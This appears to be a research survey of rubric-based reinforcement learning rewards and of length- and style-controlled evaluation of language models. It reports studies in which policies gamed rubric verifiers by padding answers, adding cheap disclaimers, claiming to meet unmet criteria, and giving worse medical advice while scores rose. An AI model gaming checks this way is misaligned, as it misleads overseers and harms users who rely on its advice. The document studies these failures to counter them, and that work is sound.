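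## Do rubrics stop a model from scoring on form?

Rubrics make it harder for an answer to score well on style alone, but they give a policy a new way to get high scores without giving better answers. In two medical experiments, policies trained on rubric rewards wrote answers roughly three to four times as long as before. These answers met more of the criteria, but judges given no rubric usually preferred the answers from the model before this training.

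### What a checklist should fix

When an LLM judge gives one overall score, length or confident wording can affect all of it. A rubric divides the grade into narrower questions that bold type shouldn't affect, such as whether an answer tells a patient to seek urgent care. A developer can also read the criteria and see which ones the answer passed. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reward as "decomposed and auditable rather than a scalar to be trusted". It cites Gunjal and colleagues, who reported gains of up to 31% from training on rubrics rather than overall ratings. That figure comes from HealthBench, where judges grade medical answers against physicians' criteria, so the test resembles the training.

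Most rubric rewards are a weighted sum:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the LLM judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. (Some rubrics also subtract points for faults.) Researchers often call a judge in this role a *verifier*.

A rubric can still reward style if some of its criteria measure style. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which every criterion has the same weight. An answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France, even though it names the wrong city.

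### Credit for things an answer doesn't say

A rubric also depends on a verifier that grades answers correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, they trained one policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

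Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects. Let $N=1$ if the verifier credits a criterion that it did not credit 25 steps earlier, and $J=1$ if all three panel models reject that criterion. Summing over all prompts and criteria gives

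$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

If ten criteria of equal weight are newly credited and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The exploitation rate covers only new credit, so it climbs when real gains run out, even if the policy keeps gaining false credit at the same pace. A rate of 65% therefore doesn't mean that most of what the policy learned was fake. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's score kept rising. The weak verifier was useful for about half the run and mildly harmful afterwards. The medical exploitation rate also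 climbed by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models explain and sort 53,447 false credits, which fell into three kinds of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some, such as giving three examples without the required explanation of each. In 35%, the verifier credited a claim or reason that was not stated in the answer. In 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both.

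These errors reward an answer for resembling a good one, though none involves a preference for headings or bold type. An answer that touches on the right topics can earn credit for claims it doesn't make. A policy can also simply assert that it has met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a policy did this increasingly often, even where the requested derivation was missing, and that the judge could give such answers high scores. Phrase matching flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 answers. Nobody had planted a reward for self-praise in this judge, whereas Wang and colleagues had planted one in theirs.

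### Why judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model

A better verifier doesn't solve the whole problem. The panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained under the strong verifier on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
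| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put much more weight on what to include than on what to avoid. In a sample of 500 medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, and 8.6% to criteria about errors or unwanted content. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 26% to 60%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

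Answers in the strong-verifier run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and another of their results helps to explain why. When the untrained model saw the rubric in its prompt, its medical answers scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score the policy under the weak verifier reached without seeing the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria if it knew what they were. A policy that can't see the rubric has a better chance of meeting the criteria if it includes whatever might be on it.

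The judges without a rubric were not neutral, though, because they were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Meeting more of the "include this" criteria was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of false claims, so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from making more claims. The overall rating fell much less on HealthBench's prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41.

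### Mistakes in the rubric itself

Many developers have a language model write their rubrics, and these rubrics can have gaps that no verifier would catch. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer names the capital of France. An answer that says Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics on 150 questions that ask for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One question asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence contained no such number. The generated rubric explicitly rewarded sounding certain, with 15 of its 100 points for avoiding any hedging, and it offered another 20 for answering 0.0%. An answer of "0.0%" scored 100, while an explanation that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

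Such attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. The attackers could read the rubric, which a policy in training can't. The rate also depends on which model decides whether an answer is unsupported. On the same 45 attacks, it ranged from 33% to 76%, depending on that model's configuration.

Yang and colleagues try to find gaps in a rubric before training. One model writes bad answers that earn full marks, another repairs the rubric to catch them, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

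### How cheap criteria outweigh an important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the damage to adding scores together in a weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, which also supplied the rubrics for Mahmoud's experiments, and measured two things on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of rubric used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user.

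Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave these scores. Scores also fell with two other judges, but by different amounts. They fell from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with a judge from the same family as the training verifier.

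In a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly that a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning, which a small model doesn't reliably have, while reminding the patient to drink water takes none. If the two carry equal weight, the model can get the decision wrong and recover the lost points by including the reminder.

The researchers checked this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer that drops its main advice and adds a medical term would therefore score higher than the original.

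### All-or-nothing groups

The remedy that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes is called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k} g_i}{\sum_k W_k},$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ is the sum of their weights.

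Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has nine equally weighted criteria in three groups. Answer A is short and tells the patient to call an ambulance. Answers B and C leave out that advice but include much more information.

| Answer | Urgent action (of 3) | Causes (of 3) | Communication (of 3) | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
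| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The weighted sum ranks A last. Grouping ranks A above B, because B's scattered points now earn nothing. C still ranks first even though it omits the ambulance, because the group scores are added together and two complete groups outweigh one.

Grouping also makes the reward for meeting one criterion depend on how often the policy meets the others. If it meets each of the other two criteria in a group of three only one time in ten, meeting the third adds on average a hundredth of the group's weight (assuming the three are independent). Under the weighted sum, it would add a third.

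For each group of criteria, the verifier reads a paragraph describing the group and returns a single verdict. The paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names a fault that makes the answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. For a question about pain after a car accident, an answer fails the group on recognising an emergency if it presents the situation as non-urgent. Failure clauses cover faults that no criterion forbids. With them, adding a needless test to an answer lowered its score by 5.8 points.

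*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter rule that sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. If calling an ambulance were essential, B and C would both get zero reward. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead adjusts the credit for each criterion based on how that criterion depends on the others.

Strict rules can reduce how much a model learns under GRPO, which gets no training signal from a prompt when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. In a variant of ProRubric that put every criterion into one group, this happened on about two thirds of prompts. Appropriateness stayed level with ProRubric's, but coverage dropped from 35.0 to 33.5.

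### Was it length or the way the points add up?

The trained answers were four times as long, so length is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers compared several changes to the training, and the table gives each trained policy's average over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
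| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Cutting answers by 42% left appropriateness almost unchanged. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third, while shortening answers by only 11%. A length limit doesn't remove the incentive to include easy items, so the policy can still fill the smaller space with them.

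The result doesn't show that length is harmless, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The weighted-sum runs that stayed closest to the original length, at 4,100 characters, had a strong KL penalty. They scored 49.3 for appropriateness but gained only 1.8 points of coverage.

The researchers argue that the main cause, at least in medicine and dialogue, is how the reward combines the criteria. But when they added a single criterion to the weighted sum, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. They discount this result because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Still, it fits Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics omit important things. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness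 to 43.1, so the two explanations seem complementary.

For the "one overall score" row, the verifier read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This did as well as ProRubric, as did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group, so all-or-nothing scoring is not essential. The result counts against the original argument for rubrics, that separate checks should be safer than one overall impression. A checklist may be more useful as guidance for a judge than as a list of items to add up.

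ProRubric's score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and its answers are still more than three times as long. The edited answers suggest this is because ProRubric reduced the reward for padding without giving much more weight to the main decision. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points, down from 7.3, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. Combining ProRubric with a moderate KL penalty gave a better balance, with appropriateness at 48.0, coverage at 30.5 and answers of about 4,900 characters.

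Penalising unneeded content directly may work better. A coverage reward measures only *recall*, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a *precision* term, which requires each part of the answer to be both necessary and correct. Models trained on coverage alone beat the untrained model in only 10.6% of comparisons on RubricHub's medical prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench. With the precision term, these figures rose to 68.0% and 74.1%, while answers were shorter and coverage was similar.

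### Where the collapse did not occur

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers science, general dialogue and writing. For these comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. The last column shows how often each of two judges preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum policy. The judges saw no rubric, and the figures exclude ties and inconsistent verdicts.

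| Domain | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | Untrained model preferred (DeepSeek-V4-Pro / GPT-5.6-luna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% / 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% / 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% / 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% / 1% |

Only medicine shows a clear loss on every measure. Writing improved on all of them, and the researchers don't know why. In dialogue, appropriateness fell a little, but both judges preferred the trained policy.

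The science results depend heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained policy's fuller answers, even though it faulted almost all of them for redundancy when asked separately. GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the shorter answers. Many criteria in the science rubrics require a derivation, so merely naming an item earns little reward. In 195 of 300 edited science answers, doing so left the reward unchanged. But the rubrics did reward correct material that nobody had asked for, and the policy learned to add it.

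### Is a cheap verifier good enough?

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the warning about weak verifiers. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench and on finance and legal questions from PRBench, a similar benchmark for professional work. Twelve models served as verifiers. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which did no grading during training, then scored the trained models against the rubrics.

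Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, as the verifier scored on average one point out of 100 below the best policy in each comparison. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with the three expensive models. Choosing the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy cut the grading cost by 99.7% and lowered scores by 2.7 points on average, but by 6.2 points on the mixed HealthBench test.

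A verifier's accuracy did not reliably predict how well the policy trained with it scored. Grok 4.20 agreed with the expensive models less often than GPT-OSS-20B did, but the policy trained with Grok 4.20 scored 46 on HealthBench, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 37. Very poor verifiers did harm training, and with one of them the smallest policy's answers shrank to about one token.

Much of the conflict with the other studies comes from how Plesner and colleagues measure "good enough". They compare verifiers with one another by rubric score, which corresponds to coverage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. They did not adjust the scores for length or have judges without a rubric compare the trained policies with the untrained ones. A policy could therefore match the best one in their tests and still give worse medical advice than it did before training.

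The length of the answers gives some reason to suspect this. On PRBench, the average answer grew under every verifier, from about 1,900 tokens (legal) and 2,400 (finance) to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end, 35% to 96% of answers were cut off at the limit. As Plesner and colleagues acknowledge, these figures don't show whether the added length is useful detail or padding, and they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking.

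Training time may explain another part of the disagreement. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policies on HealthBench after 100 steps, the policy trained with the weak verifier scored 25.5 and the one trained with the strong verifier scored 26.6. By step 450 the scores were 27.7 and 31.6, because the weak-verifier policy had peaked at step 200 and then declined. Plesner's HealthBench runs stopped at about 100 steps and the PRBench runs at about 50, with a similar number of prompts per step. These runs may have ended before a weak verifier could noticeably hurt performance, but the models and settings differ and nobody has tested this.

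The two studies disagree about whether a more accurate verifier gives a better policy. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it did, but they compared only two verifiers in full training runs. The stronger of the two, GPT-OSS-120B, was also among the twelve that Plesner and colleagues tried. On finance, it agreed with the expensive models on 90% of criteria and Gemma 4 26B agreed with them on 89%, yet the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 38 and the one trained with Gemma scored 45. The gap that Lamparth and colleagues describe between measuring a judge and optimising against it could explain this result.

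Better verification slowed the growth in length in Mahmoud's medical runs, where answers grew 4.1-fold under the weak verifier and 2.8-fold under the strong one. Plesner's PRBench runs show no such difference, but nearly every policy was close to the token limit, which would have hidden any difference.

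## How do length-controlled and style-controlled evaluations work, and what do they miss?

Length-controlled and style-controlled evaluations estimate how a model would have scored if its answers had been as long, or as heavily formatted, as its rival's. Researchers usually fit a regression that predicts existing verdicts partly from length or formatting, then remove the estimated effect of those features from the score. This makes padding much less effective at raising scores, but it can also remove credit for useful detail, and it corrects only for features that researchers have thought to measure.

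### The win rate at equal length

In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval at first made no correction for length, because in the data its developers analysed, people had shown a preference for longer answers similar to the judge's. Once there was a public leaderboard, though, models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

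Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They modelled the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\Delta L/s\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

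where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, $\Delta L$ is how much longer the tested model's answer is, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The model term is the general gap in strength. The length term uses the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out, so another 500 characters matter less when an answer is already much longer than its rival. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ stands for how hard the instruction is for the baseline. If the baseline is poor at coding, for example, rivals will tend to win on coding prompts, and this term accounts for that.

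After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

Suppose the fit gives a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 500 characters. The table shows the calculation for three instructions.

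| Extra characters | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win probability | With the length term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | +0.37 | +0.2 | 54% | 45% |
| 500 | +0.61 | +0.3 | 62% | 48% |
| 1,000 | +0.77 | −0.5 | 47% | 29% |
| Average | | | 54% | 40% |

The regression attributes the model's apparent lead over the baseline to length. Doubling the extra text from 500 to 1,000 characters raises the length term by only about a quarter.

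The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%. Dubois and colleagues also fit each model separately, so adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

### What changed on the leaderboard

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a developer could raise the score by making answers wordier. They ran the same models with a standard prompt, a verbose prompt that asked for as much detail as possible, and a concise prompt that asked for the shortest answer that still contained the necessary information. The table compares the concise and verbose prompts.

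| Model | Raw win rate, concise → verbose | Gap | Length-controlled, concise → verbose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 → 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 → 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 → 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 → 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 → 22.0 | 6.2 |

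For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and verbose prompts shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. The correction did less to narrow the gap for the other three models. Claude 2.1's went from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly. The main measure of sensitivity fell from 25% to 10%, but it divides the spread by the score, so part of the fall comes from these models' higher scores after the correction.

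The remaining gaps may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be concise may leave out something the reader needs, and a good evaluation should penalize that. The regression may also have removed too little of the effect of length. This test can't separate the two explanations, because the prompts changed the content of the answers along with their length.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. There was little room for improvement, and the evidence for a real difference is suggestive rather than firm (a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07). The likely explanation for the rise is that AlpacaEval's judge gave length more weight than the voters did. Later analysis showed that the voters favoured longer answers too, and Arena's ranking did not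 correct for this at the time.

Models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model using best-of-16 selection, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, deliberately or not.

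### Style control on human votes

Chatbot Arena's developers applied the same idea to people. The site's leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry regression to turn visitors' votes into a score for each model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, from 2024, the research group then running the site added four features of the answers to that regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

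$$\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{A,k}-f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k}+f_{B,k}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $f_{A,k}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is how much voters reward that feature. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

Dividing the difference by the sum makes it proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get a ratio of 0.33. The normalisation then expresses each feature in standard deviations so that the coefficients can be compared.

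The table gives the coefficients from 2024 and from an updated version in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues published in April 2025. The last column uses the 2025 coefficients to show how likely an answer is to win if it is one standard deviation ahead on that feature, when the two models are equally strong and the answers are otherwise alike.

| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, all four features | 2025 | Chance of winning (2025) |
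|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.3% |

Length has by far the largest effect. On an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a length coefficient of 0.238 corresponds to about 41 points, and the coefficient for bold corresponds to about 2.

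However, a small coefficient for lists means only that list counts add little to the prediction once length is known. Adding a list to a given answer could still sway voters. Answers with many lists also tend to be long, so the regression splits the credit between the two features. When the 2024 regression left out length, the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large.

Controlling for all four features changed some models' ranks substantially. In the overall ranking, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to share first place, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

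A model's change in rank depends on both the coefficients and how its style compares with that of competing models. Controlling only for length lifted Claude 3 Opus to 14th, while controlling only for formatting lifted it to 8th, even though length has the larger coefficient.

All of these coefficients describe human preferences. Arena-Hard-Auto, the automatic benchmark of difficult requests, offers the same correction for an LLM judge. It uses the same four features in the same kind of regression but fits it to the judge's verdicts, so the coefficients describe what that judge rewards. A developer can't reuse them for another judge, because judges differ in how they treat length and formatting.

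Human votes may not even need correcting. If visitors like a well-organised answer, formatting is part of what makes it useful to them, and LMSYS acknowledges that how a model says something matters to people. The uncorrected ranking predicts which model visitors will prefer, while the corrected one estimates which they would prefer if the measured style features were equal.

### Tone and emojis

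By 2025, the models on Arena had become noticeably more expressive, and Chen and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each model's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages. "Very positive" meant enthusiastic and cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

Very positive replies had a coefficient of +0.029 and positive ones +0.015, against −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so they had almost no association with votes once the regression accounted for tone and the other features. When the regression left out length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to +0.042, another sign that these features are correlated.

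Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after this correction, while Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose.

The tone voters prefer may also depend on the request. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users asked the chatbot to insult them for fun and were pleased when it did this well. These win rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the replies, so they don't measure the effect of tone alone. But if the explanation is right, a single coefficient for each tone averages over requests where users welcome that tone and requests where they don't.

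### What Arena shows by default

The site, now called Arena, appears to rank text models with style control by default. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the leaderboard for models with web search would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style had different effects there. That exception implies that style control was the default elsewhere, and no scoring change logged up to late October 2026 reverses that default.

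Arena's other material supports this. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* uses style-controlled overall scores to compare votes from the old and new versions of the site. In *Text style control is out of sync*, Hugging Face user andreferretti pointed out that a model in Arena's top ten was missing from Arena's published dataset of style-controlled scores. A maintainer updated the dataset in response, which suggests that the leaderboard and the dataset are supposed to match.

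Arena has since used the same method for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary conversations that the site had turned into comparisons of two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and answers from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for four of its leaderboards, including text.

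### A price per character on HealthBench

Health benchmarks need a different correction because they score each answer against a rubric instead of comparing two answers. Since April 2026, OpenAI has applied a length adjustment to the scores it reports on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a version for questions from clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers may contain more of value but also have more chances to meet criteria that award points, and that unnecessarily long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians.

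If $L$ is the average length of the answers in characters, the adjusted score is

$$\text{adjusted}=\text{raw}-k\cdot\frac{L-2000}{500}.$$

The length penalty $k$ is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on its hard subset and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. It is 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. OpenAI estimated these penalties by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how their scores changed.

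OpenAI changed the length deliberately, so the slope can't arise solely because better models tend to write more, as it could in a regression on votes. But a model set to be more verbose also gives more information, so the slope still combines the value of that information with the advantage of touching on more criteria.

The table combines the HealthBench results in that card with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses the same formula.

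| Model | Raw score | Average characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. Its answers were 2,222 characters over the threshold, which lowered its score by 13.3 points. GPT-6 Astra, whose answers were less than half as long, has the highest adjusted score, although four of the other six models have higher raw scores. A reader who saw only the raw scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at answering health questions, but the adjusted scores show a small improvement.

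Some of these comparisons depend heavily on the exact length penalty. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5 by 0.6 points at a penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters, but the two would tie at about 2.7, and GPT-5 would lead at any lower penalty. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.1 is much less sensitive and would hold at any penalty above about 1.5.

HealthBench Professional shows clear progress with or without the adjustment. GPT-5.1 scored 48.0 before it and 39.6 after, while GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 before and 64.7 after. OpenAI now recommends this version for comparing the strongest models because it believes scores on the original are nearing the limit set by grading noise.

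Researchers outside OpenAI have also adopted the adjustment. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports the length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional's 525 cases. But the size of the penalty for extra characters is based on OpenAI's own models. The adjustment will penalize another company's model too much if its extra characters improve its answers more than they did for OpenAI's models, and too little if they are mostly padding.

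### When the correction takes away earned credit

All these methods are designed to remove the average benefit of length. But the tests of length bias showed that the extra words in a longer answer often carry information the reader wants, and a regression that includes only length can't separate the value of that information from the judge's preference for length itself.

Suppose an answer's log-odds of winning rise by $a$ for each unit of extra length and by $c$ for each unit of extra useful information, $\Delta I$. Suppose also that longer answers tend to be more informative, with each unit of length bringing $k$ units of information on average. The true relation and the one that the regression can see are then roughly

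$$\theta+a\,\Delta L+c\,\Delta I\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta+(a+ck)\,\Delta L.$$

If $a=0.2$, $c=0.5$ and $k=0.6$, the estimated length coefficient is 0.5. Only 0.2 of that is bias, but the correction removes all 0.5. A model that writes longer answers because it covers more of what the user needs therefore loses credit for that coverage, along with any reward for padding.

The error also differs between models, because length control subtracts the same average credit per extra word from each. A model whose extra words are unusually informative keeps only the credit above that average, whereas the judge may have given a repetitive model less credit for its extra words to begin with.

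LMSYS note that a worked explanation could make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They call their analysis observational and propose randomised trials. Even a trial that isolated the effect of length would give an average, which could hide large differences between prompts. Arena treats web search separately, which shows that the weights for ordinary chat don't suit every kind of request.

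The prediction at equal length can also go beyond the data. If a model's answers are almost always about 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, the leaderboard contains hardly any comparisons at equal length, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the length curve. Dubois and colleagues describe equal length as a simplifying assumption. They tested the method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions, with one judge prompt.

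### Biases that aren't in the regression

A correction for length leaves the judge's other biases in place unless they correlate with length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval has no term for bold type or lists, although Dubois and colleagues note that a developer could add one. In the formatting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO made bold type far more common and also raised the policy's length-controlled win rate. The win rate can't separate the effect of better content from that of the judge's preference for bold type.

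Adding terms to the regression helps only with features that a developer can name and count. Arena's regression covered length, headers, bold and lists in 2024, and emojis and tone were considered for inclusion only after models had visibly changed. Replies that open with "Okay", a habit that Baldo and colleagues found, would be easy to count, but somebody has to notice the habit first. A false claim that sounds expert is much harder to measure, and a regression that controlled for expert wording would also penalise real experts.

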